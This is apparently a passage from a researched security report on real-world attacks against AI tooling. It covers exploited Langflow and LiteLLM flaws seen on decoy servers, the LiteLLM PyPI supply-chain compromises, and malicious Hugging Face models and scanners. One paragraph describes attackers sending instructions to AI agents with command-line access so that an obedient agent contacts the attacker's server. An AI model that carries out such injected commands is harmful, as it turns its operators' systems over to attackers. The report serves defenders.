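These totals can't be added or compared, because an attempt, a successful attempt and a session are different things.

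Reiter and colleagues followed two attackers on two Langflow decoys. One attacker entered through CVE-2026-5027 on May 20, eight days after VulnCheck put the decoy online, and over the following weeks installed remote-access tools and ran a program that collected credentials. VulnCheck investigated on June 8 and listed the flaw as exploited the same day, 19 days after the break-in, even though the machine's only purpose was to catch attackers.

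The other attacker entered on April 22 through the year-old CVE-2025-3248 and began mining cryptocurrency in late May. In June the attacker turned off the machine's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install another program, and began scanning for other targets. VulnCheck added the second flaw to its list the next day.

Wiz found that attackers had adapted their tools to AI software. Some read the LiteLLM master key from the memory of the running program, since the key may not be in any file on the disk. On gateways that still had the default master key, attackers asked the model behind them to name itself, perhaps to decide whether the access was worth stealing. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Anthropic's Claude Code. An administrator would be less likely to suspect such a folder on a machine with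 AI tools.

Some of the attacks Wiz saw may not have needed a CVE. Attackers sent instructions to AI agents, hoping that an agent with command-line access would carry them out. An agent that followed them contacted the attacker's server, which confirmed that the method worked. Wiz observed the commands that ran but not the instructions, so it could only reconstruct their likely wording. Zenity and Pillar Security also describe attackers using exposed systems to run their own AI work on someone else's model or to sell access to it.

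A compromised decoy proves that someone has a working attack, and its logs can show what the intruder does next. But Sysdig put its Langflow decoys online only after the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 was published, so it could have missed an attack in the first hours after publication.

Decoys also can't show how many real systems attackers have entered. The 15,000 successful attacks that VulnCheck recorded were on machines it had left vulnerable on purpose. One of them ran an old version of Langflow with automatic login turned on, and a newer server that required a login might have withstood the same attempts. Estimating the number of real victims would require knowing at least how many real servers are vulnerable. VulnCheck's scans found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet. That is a serious problem because the servers are full of cloud keys, but it is far fewer than Sysdig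 suggests when it infers a large number of exposed installations from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars. A star only means that someone bookmarked the project.

The choice of decoys also affects the results. VulnCheck set up Langflow decoys because it expected attackers to target Langflow. Seven of the 28 exploited AI flaws it added in the first half of 2026 are in Langflow, and that share might be smaller if VulnCheck had watched other products as closely. Microsoft's cases are a useful check because they come from investigations of break-ins, and two of the three involved products that Wiz doesn't name among its decoys.

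### How many AI vulnerabilities have known exploitation?

The answer depends partly on what counts as an AI vulnerability. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues count 2,130 AI-related CVEs published in 2025, or 4.4% of all CVEs that year, and forecast 2,800 to 3,600 for 2026. Their definition is broad enough that graphics drivers and other hardware account for about half of the AI-related CVEs they found between 2018 and 2025.

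Kaspersky counted 935 vulnerabilities in AI and language-model services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 for the earlier quarter, far below Trend Micro's pace of more than 500 a quarter in 2025, so the two companies must be counting very different things. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, separates flaws in the AI supply chain from adversarial attacks on AI itself. By that division, the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws in this section are mostly ordinary software mistakes in products used for AI.

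Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of them, or about 52. This figure overstates the number of flaws attacked, because Expel also counts proof-of-concept code and high EPSS scores, which are predictions of exploitation. Its figures for individual products are even less useful. Nine of the ten products it describes have exactly three flaws with exploit evidence, which suggests that Expel chose the top three for each and did not count the rest.

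A rough estimate is possible from VulnCheck's 28 newly exploited AI flaws in the first half of 2026:

- Half of Trend Micro's forecast for 2026 is 1,400 to 1,800 CVEs, which gives a share of 1.6% to 2.0%.
- If all the hardware CVEs in the forecast are left out, the share rises to between 2.4% and 3.1%.
- For software of all kinds, Garrity reports 1.4% for the same six months.

The estimate suggests that attackers exploit AI flaws about as often as other flaws, or perhaps up to twice as often. It is crude, because VulnCheck and Trend Micro may define AI products differently and some of the 28 flaws have CVEs from earlier years. A second comparison gives a similar result. AI products accounted for almost 6% of the flaws VulnCheck added in the half-year, according to CyberScoop, compared with 4.4% of all CVEs in Trend Micro's count for 2025.

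Products vary widely around the average, and the number of CVEs in a product is a poor guide to how often attackers exploit it. Expel tracks 121 Langflow CVEs, so the twelve known to have been exploited are about 10% of the total. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can run commands on its user's computer, had more than 200 new CVEs in the second quarter alone, according to Kaspersky. Yet VulnCheck found only 28 newly exploited flaws in all AI products over six months.

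### What the attacked products have in common

| Flaw | Does an attacker need a login? | What the vulnerable function is for | What attackers sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | No | Running public workflows | API keys, database passwords |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | No | Checking API keys | Provider keys |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Yes, unless combined with the Starlette flaw | Starting tools to test a connection | Provider keys, computing power |
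| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | No, a made-up token is enough | Giving users access to tools | Lists of available models |
| Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | No | Running workflows | Secrets, computing power |

Most of the attacks in the table need no valid login. Wiz points out that many AI tools, including Langflow, Flowise and Ollama, don't require one when first installed. People also often put the affected products on the internet so colleagues or customers can use them. Reiter and colleagues note that Langflow's public sharing feature encourages this, because it lets outsiders try a workflow without installing anything.

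Several of the products also run code as part of their normal work, so a missing login check can be enough to let an attacker run a program on the server. On an ordinary website, an attacker who gets past the login may still need a second flaw to do that. Expel traces six exploited Langflow flaws to the same failure, in which a function runs code or a workflow without properly checking who sent the request. The SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM is an exception, since attackers used it to read a database.

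Finally, the products store keys. Workflow tools do so as well as gateways, and theirs often include passwords for databases and cloud accounts.

This evidence doesn't prove that the four features cause attacks, because nobody has compared the exploited AI flaws with a matched group of unexploited ones. Attackers may have ignored many flaws with the same features. The decoys' bias towards internet-facing products may also make internet exposure look more common among exploited flaws than it is.

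A case from Sysdig comes closer to a fair test, because the company watched one attacker use two flaws against the same Langflow server in the same week. CVE-2026-33017, which Sysdig scores at 9.3, needs no login. CVE-2026-55255, scored at 9.9, lets a logged-in user run another user's workflow. The attacker worked hard at the first and sent only two requests for the second, despite its higher severity score. This is evidence from only one attacker.

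The omissions from VulnCheck's list fit the same pattern. Garrity names gateways, agent builders, model servers and workflow tools, but not PyTorch, TensorFlow or Transformers, the libraries at the bottom of the stack. An attacker on the internet usually can't connect to a numerical library directly and has to send it malicious input through another program. Such attacks are also harder to notice, so these libraries' absence from the list is weaker evidence of safety than a web application's absence would be.

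## What changes when the package itself is malicious?

The Langflow and LiteLLM flaws described so far are programming mistakes. To exploit one, an attacker has to find a server that contains it and send that server the right input, and many such flaws stay latent for years. A malicious package already contains the attacker's code, which runs when the victim installs or imports the package. It has no latent stage, because the attack begins when the attacker publishes the package, and any machine that has run the code has already been attacked.

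Build systems and developers' laptops install packages most often. A build system may download dozens of packages several times a day, while production usually receives a finished image later. A malicious package therefore tends to first compromise machines that a team would call "not in production", and these often hold credentials for publishing software or reading training data.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, often under a name that resembles a popular one. Careful users can avoid many of these, but malware in a new release of a package that a team already uses and trusts is much harder to avoid. LiteLLM's users faced this twice in 2026.

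### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credential

The first LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to release a malicious version of Trivy on March 19, 2026. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's automated builds. A tag is a label that can be moved from one copy of the code to another, so projects that had chosen an older version of the add-on also got the malicious code.

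LiteLLM's build pipeline also ran Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline installed the scanner without specifying a version, and the malicious copy stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, also attribute the theft to running every pipeline step in the same environment and permanently storing the publishing credentials there. The vulnerability scan could therefore read those credentials, even though it didn't need permission to publish anything.

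On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload two releases directly to PyPI. They differ in what makes the malicious code run:

- **Version 1.82.7** has the code in a file belonging to LiteLLM's gateway server, and Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that a program has to import the package before the code runs.
- **Version 1.82.8** also has a file named litellm_init.pth. Python processes files of this type whenever it starts, so the code runs with any Python program on the machine, even one that never uses LiteLLM.

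Sources disagree on whether importing any part of version 1.82.7 is enough to run the malicious code. The advisory in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, says the code in both releases runs when a program imports any module from the package. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* says the program has to import the gateway module. A team that can't tell which modules its programs imported should assume that the code ran.

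The code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, shell histories and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent what it found to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) adds that the code requested access tokens from cloud providers' internal servers and installed a program disguised as a "System Telemetry Service" to fetch further instructions. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that on Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the code also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install itself on every machine.

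FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. A plugin in an engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malicious file started a second Python program, which ran the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer. When users discussed the attack on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the thread, and someone using the owner's account closed it.

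### How long the March releases were online

The published times differ by hours:

| Source | Period on March 24 (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaffer, time until quarantine | From 10:39 | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI, time until quarantine | Clock times not given | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS England, as reported by The CyberSec Guru | 10:39 to 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| Dholakia and Jaffer, period in which users may have been affected | 10:39 to 16:00 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

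The 40-minute figure is very probably wrong. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute exposure would mean PyPI quarantined the releases before anyone reported them. PyPI's figure is the best estimate because PyPI carried out the quarantine. The remaining 27-minute gap between PyPI's figure and NHS England's has no obvious explanation, though the choice of start time matters a little, since the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The 16:00 limit, by which LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the releases, is the safest of these for an investigation.

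Download counts vary for a similar reason. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports "over 40 thousand". *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, a weaker source, reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 1,020 a minute. PyPI's figures average about 780 a minute, so the lower counts probably cover only the first part of the exposure.

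PyPI also used the downloads to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest:

- LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute.
- In 152 minutes that would be about 258,000 installations.
- The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of this, and PyPI gives the range as 40% to 50%.

This assumes that the download rate on the morning of March 24 matched the weekly average. The 119,000 downloads may also represent fewer than 119,000 victims, because one build system can download the same release many times.

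### Who reported harm

Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first company to officially confirm a breach, according to Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected firms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. FutureSearch had little damage and lost no user data.

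In August two security companies published much larger numbers based on files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK linked about 434,000 files to more than 2,500 organizations. Hudson Rock found 433,909 files in its archive, and Infostealers reports that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 records from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. The two companies probably had the same files, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The number of build records is close to PyPI's download count, but this is probably a coincidence, because Hudson Rock counted only records it could link to a company.

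The Hacker News (2026) points out that these totals are not victim counts, and CPO Magazine quotes CloudSEK's own warning that they describe exposure and do not prove that every listed organization was compromised. An organization's name can appear in a build record because of a shared service or an employee's email address. The files are still good evidence that the malware collected secrets from many build systems, which is hard to learn from public statements because so few companies have made them.

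### A malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM made its releases harder to forge. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, signed Docker images and PyPI's Trusted Publishing. With Trusted Publishing, PyPI accepts releases from a particular build workflow, which gets a short-lived credential. PyPI can also publish an attestation, a signed statement of which workflow produced a release. This kind of record, of where and how software was built, is called build provenance.

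These measures address the March attack well. The attackers used a stolen permanent token to upload their releases from outside LiteLLM's pipeline, and a user who expected an attestation could have noticed that it was missing. But on October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack back to a mistake in May:

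1. On May 27 a LiteLLM employee accidentally published the master key to an internal tool that let AI agents propose code changes. The team removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On October 10 the attacker used the key to get into the tool and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.
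3. The attacker tried to change the release workflow so that it would fetch code from another repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.
4. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, and any two engineers could now approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

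The fake repository belonged to "Berri-AI", while the real one belongs to "BerriAI". Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, notes that the release's signature and origin therefore looked correct. Provenance can show that a package came through the expected workflow, but not that the workflow is free of tampering or that the code is harmless.

Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code might have exposed the attack, because the code under the official 1.107.0 tag was clean. LiteLLM had checked older releases this way after the March attack. The comparison would not help if an attacker had also put the malicious code into the official repository.

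The release was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because the team had to wake the people who could remove them. The official Docker image had been safe in March because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, but in October the image itself was malicious, as were the images behind general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". A production gateway that restarted and fetched "latest" at noon would have run the attacker's code, which would have had access to its customers' provider keys.

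### Similar attacks on other packages

Three days after the first LiteLLM attack, the same campaign compromised telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. PyPI quarantined the package 3 hours and 42 minutes after the malicious upload. On May 11, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral's models.

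The malicious code in mistralai runs when a program imports the package. Dholakia and Jaffer explain that LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. Using Mistral's models therefore doesn't by itself expose a company, but importing the package can, even in a test program that has never sent a request to Mistral.

In an older case, from December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released every day, depended on a package called torchtriton that the PyTorch team kept on its own server. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed the PyPI copy instead. This method, called dependency confusion, didn't require the attacker to steal a credential. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and December 30 could get the attacker's version, which collected SSH keys and other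 files once a program imported it. The PyTorch team responded by renaming the dependency and reserving the new name on PyPI.

### How databases record malicious packages

The March releases of LiteLLM have several identifiers. OSV lists the Python community's advisory as PYSEC-2026-2. A copy of that advisory, which Schaumann (2026) sent to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, includes the alias MAL-2026-2144, where "MAL" marks a malicious package. GitHub's identifier is GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76, which GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) also uses. None of these records gives the releases a CVE of their own.

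A CVE usually describes a mistake that a maintainer can fix, and the LiteLLM source code had no mistake to fix in this case. Without a CVE, CISA can't add a malicious release to the KEV catalog, and a scanner that looks up only CVEs won't report it.

The Trivy attack, CVE-2026-33634, is an exception. The CyberSec Guru reports that CISA has added it to the KEV catalog. The same article says the CVE record now lists LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 among the affected software. Someone who searches by CVE might therefore find the LiteLLM releases, but under the identifier for Trivy, the scanner that led to their compromise.

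Even a scanner that uses OSV has two problems. First, the advisory came out at 16:15 UTC, after LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the releases, so it couldn't have prevented any installation during the attack. Second, a scanner usually examines the software currently on a machine. Many build systems create a temporary machine for each job and delete it minutes later. If such a machine installed version 1.82.8 on March 24, a scan on March 25 would find nothing, although the attacker would still have the credentials.

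Upgrading the package on a laptop clears the scanner's warning, but the stolen keys keep working. The FBI warned about this in July, according to the CyberSec Guru, because the attackers might still hold valid credentials from TeamPCP's victims months later.

### Triage without a severity score

For a malicious package, a team needs to answer three questions that a CVSS score doesn't cover.

**Did any installation resolve to the malicious version while it was available?** An installation resolves to a version when the installer chooses it, whether or not anyone asked for LiteLLM by name. Investigators can check this in build logs, lockfiles and package caches even after the machine is gone. Caches can also supply a malicious file after PyPI has removed it, so an installation made after the removal isn't necessarily safe.

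Dholakia and Jaffer published scripts that search build logs for the March releases, but both need adjusting. The GitHub version stops at 12:44 UTC by default, at least 27 minutes before PyPI's quarantine. Its search pattern matches "litellm-1.82.8" but not "litellm==1.82.8", the format the installer uv uses to report installed packages.

**On which machines did this happen?** The list should include laptops, notebook servers and temporary build machines. The malicious code in versions 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 runs every time Python starts, so "pip show", a common command for checking a package's version, would run it again. LiteLLM recommended that command in March. In October, Cornelißen reports, LiteLLM warned users not to begin by running "pip install" on a suspect machine, for the same reason. Searching the disk for the malicious files avoids the problem.

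The malicious code could read every secret on the machine that the Python program had permission to open, not only those used for LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs advises defenders to assume that any machine or build job that installed the March releases exposed all its credentials. According to Cornelißen, LiteLLM's October advice is to assume theft if the machine had internet access. A team should revoke those credentials without waiting for proof that anyone has used them.

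Suppose Pellworth goes through its records for March 24:

| Machine | What the records show | Credentials in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Image built on March 18 with LiteLLM 1.82.6 | None exposed |
| Staging copy | The same image | None exposed |
| Build system | A test job installed 1.82.8 at 11:20 UTC, as a dependency of another tool | Permission to publish images |
| Notebook server | A researcher installed 1.82.8 at 14:30 UTC from the company's package cache | Key to the training data |

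Production and staging never had the malicious package, so a scan of both would come back clean. But the attacker may now be able to publish an image that both will fetch. Pellworth should revoke the publishing credential and the cloud key the same day. It should also stop production from fetching new images, check every image published since 11:20 and rebuild the build system from scratch. The notebook server shows why the cache matters, since PyPI had already quarantined the release by 14:30.

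### Lockfiles and waiting periods

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a program needs, including transitive dependencies, along with a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash, so it won't install a new release until someone updates the lockfile. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze", which many developers use for this purpose, has no hashes and is not a real lockfile.

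Lockfiles would have protected most teams in March and October, but only if they covered every dependency. Pellworth had locked its gateway but forgotten a test tool. LiteLLM had pinned the versions in its own Docker image but not the version of Trivy in its pipeline. A lockfile also doesn't check whether a release is malicious, so a developer who updated it at noon on March 24 would have locked in the malware.

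A waiting period reduces that risk. The team configures its installer to ignore releases less than, say, three days old, so that others have time to discover an attack. Both uv and recent versions of pip have a setting for this.

| Malicious release | Time available on PyPI |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
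| torchtriton | Up to 5 days |

Waiting one day would have avoided the first three, but even three days would not have protected everyone who installed torchtriton. These are only the attacks that somebody noticed, and quieter malware might last much longer. Waiting works partly because other people don't wait. 13 users reported the March releases to PyPI, and an early victim's crash revealed the attack. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages.

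A waiting period also delays security fixes. Attackers reportedly tried to exploit the LMDeploy flaw, Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 and LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw within a day and a half of disclosure, so a team that waited three days for every update would have left a public server open to all three after the attacks began. Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, argue that AI agents make the delay more dangerous, because attackers can use them to turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded.

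LiteLLM distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. Organizations on the registry get time to upgrade, but everyone else still has to hurry once the fix is public.

For other packages, teams usually exempt security updates from the waiting period. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, do this by default. This carries some risk, since an attacker could present a malicious release as an urgent fix. A team can limit the risk by installing only the exact version named in the official advisory and comparing it with the public source code where possible.

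The attack data supports waiting at least a day before installing routine updates. Extending the wait to three days has little added downside, because routine updates are seldom urgent. When an update fixes a flaw in a publicly exposed server, waiting is usually riskier than installing it immediately. Pellworth could therefore keep a three-day wait on its build system and notebook server, and still install LiteLLM 1.83.7 on the gateway the afternoon the SQL injection flaw became public.

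## How are pretrained models checked, and what do the checks miss?

Loading a pretrained model can run an attacker's code, much as installing a malicious package can. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, scans the files it hosts and shows the results to users. The scans find some attacks, but most of their warnings are about harmless files, and the scans can't detect whether someone has trained a model to misbehave.

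A downloaded model can be dangerous for three separate reasons:

| Problem | Does it have a CVE? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The library that loads the model has a flaw | Usually | Update the library |
| The file or its repository contains an attacker's code | No | Delete the model, and treat any machine that ran the code as compromised |
| Training has taught the model to misbehave | No | Use a different model |

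### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle file is a program that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) explains that some of the program's instructions import a Python function by name and others call that function. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it while loading the model.

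Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. It stores only a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and has no instruction for calling a function. But in March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% had models in no other format. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle copy in place, so a program may still load it.

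A repository can also include Python scripts. Publishers add them when a model has a design that the Transformers library doesn't support, and Transformers runs them if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% (*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). Safetensors doesn't help here, because the code is in a different file from the weights.

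Siddiq and colleagues also ran four scanners that Hugging Face or its users rely on, and none reported anything in the scripts that run during loading. This is weak evidence that the scripts are safe, because the scanners mainly examine model files. A general code checker found possible weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings were "assert" statements. Assert statements are usually harmless, although one caused the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-41523.

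Other formats fall between pickle and safetensors. Keras, another model library, has a format with a "safe mode" meant to stop files from running code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, describe a 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-1550, that let files run code even in that mode.

### CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch's safer loader

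PyTorch can load pickle files in a "weights-only" mode, which permits only a short list of functions. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a malicious file could still run commands in this mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. In the advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out that people chose this mode because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe.

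The flaw has a CVSS 3 score of 9.8, the same as the vLLM video flaw. That score is calculated as if no user action were needed, but somebody has to load the attacker's file. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU109603 Deserialization of Untrusted Data in PyTorch* (2025) counts this as a user action in its CVSS 4 rating. Changing only the user-interaction value in the CVSS 3 formula lowers the score to 8.8.

Digregorio and colleagues' tests also suggest that the flaw is less useful to an attacker than its score implies. They tried to use it to run code, steal a file, reveal the victim's internet address and gain remote access, but managed only part of the last. The attack took effect when they used the model, so a test that only loaded the file would have missed it.

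These sources contain no report of a real attack. Cybersecurity Help listed no public exploit in May 2025, and Garrity's list of AI products with newly known exploitation in the first half of 2026 doesn't include PyTorch. The flaw so far appears to be latent, though a team should check the current lists before relying on that. Decoys are also unlikely to record an attack of this kind.

### How many models on Hugging Face are malicious?

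Estimates of how many models are unsafe depend on what the scanner counts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but the company flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose. Digregorio and colleagues loaded models with their own tool, RE-MOAT, and looked for unexpected actions on the machine. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) also used a tool, called ModelShield, to run models and watch for harmful actions. They then ran four static scanners, which read a file without loading it, on a subset of 10,000 models.

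| Scan | Sample | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | Not stated |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 files | 23 (0.03%) | 23 |
| Ali and Case, ModelShield | 145,000 models | 41 (0.03%) | 41 |
| Ali and Case, static scanners | 10,000 models | 565 (5.7%) | 8 |

Of the 565 models that the static scanners flagged, 557 (98.6%) were harmless. JFrog (2025) had examined every model that Hugging Face marked unsafe because of a pickle scan, and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, but Ali and Case's result supports its claim. Many of the false alarms came from getattr, a Python function that legitimate libraries use all the time.

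Hugging Face's display of scan results makes false alarms more visible. The site shows results from several scanners, including VirusTotal (2025) since October 2025. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives, so a mistake by one scanner is enough to mark a harmless model unsafe. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked suspicious, including one with 3 million downloads a month. Users who see such warnings on popular models may learn to ignore them.

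Even confirmed malicious models are often not real attacks. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* counted about 100 models with harmful payloads. But JFrog told Ars Technica, in an article reposted by HITB (2024), that only 10 were "truly malicious" and that most of the others seemed to be tests by researchers or curious users. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. All 41 were among the 105,000 Hugging Face models in the sample, so they found about one real attack per 50,000 newly uploaded models.

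One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. A file size check would have exposed it, because the file was only 10 KB and the Qwen2 model it supposedly contained would need about 300 MB.

These scans probably undercount malicious models. ModelShield found five of the eight malicious models in the 10,000-model subset, and Digregorio and colleagues left out 10,815 files that needed additional packages. The rates don't measure a typical user's risk, because people download some models far more often than others.

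A flagged model can stay in use for a long time. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. Most are probably harmless, given the false-alarm rates. But the common code patterns the study extracted included no check of where a model came from, so the same projects would have little protection against a malicious one.

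### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, attackers copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository's instructions told users to run a script that pretended to load a model while fetching commands from another website. On Windows, these commands installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

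Neither converting the weights to safetensors nor leaving trust_remote_code off would have prevented this attack, because users ran the script themselves. The attackers could also change the commands without changing the repository, so a scan of its files would not have shown what the script would do next.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatically generated patterns. The download count is therefore not a useful estimate of the number of victims, and HiddenLayer has not named any victims.

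HiddenLayer linked the attack to six repositories under another account, which had used the same source of commands since April 24. It advises wiping any Windows machine that ran the script, and revoking login sessions as well as passwords, because an attacker with a stolen cookie can get in without a second login check.

### How well do scanners and safer loaders work?

Kellas and colleagues assembled a test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models, which other researchers have since used. The results below keep the original labels, though each team included a slightly different set of files.

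| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Looks for dangerous functions | 89% | 6% | Ali and Case |
| PickleScan | Looks for dangerous functions | 94% | 6% | Ali and Case |
| ModelAudit | Looks for dangerous functions and known flaws | 98% | 36% | Ali and Case |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Permits a short list of functions | 100% | 38% | Digregorio and colleagues |
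| PickleBall | Permits the functions that a model's library needs | 100% | 20% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful actions | 56% | 0% | Ali and Case |
| RE-MOAT | Runs the model and looks for unexpected actions | 74% | 0% | Digregorio and colleagues |

Even a 6% false-alarm rate makes most warnings false when few models are malicious. Suppose 8 of 10,000 models are malicious, as in Ali and Case's subset. PickleScan would catch seven or eight of them and also flag about 630 harmless models, so only about one warning in 85 would be real.

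The low detection rates of ModelShield and RE-MOAT are partly due to disagreement about what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 16 only print a message. When Digregorio and colleagues relabeled such files as harmless and removed three that work only on Windows, RE-MOAT missed none. ModelShield's more serious misses included four files that targeted Windows and couldn't run on the Linux test machine, and five that needed packages the machine didn't have. ModelShield caught those five once Ali and Case installed the packages. A malicious model might also act maliciously only on a particular input, so a clean run doesn't show that the model is safe.

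Results also depend on how researchers set up a tool. Ali and Case found that Fickling, another pickle checker, caught 2 of the 84 malicious files and flagged every harmless one. Digregorio and colleagues found that it caught all the malicious files and flagged 38% of the harmless ones. The two studies tested different versions of Fickling, which can either read files or enforce checks during loading. Differences in version and mode may explain much of the gap.

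Researchers have repeatedly built malicious models that evade scanners. Ali and Case tested 29 published variants, and the best static scanner caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29, because the variants disguise their malicious code without changing what it does to the machine.

A restricted loader is harder to evade because it rejects everything outside its list of what is allowed, but it also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models had at least one model that the weights-only mode couldn't load. The language library Flair turns the mode off for this reason, which leaves its users to rely on scanners. PickleBall blocks fewer harmless models and adds only about 2.6% to loading time, though a team would still need another way to load the 20% it rejects.

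### Weights that someone has trained to misbehave

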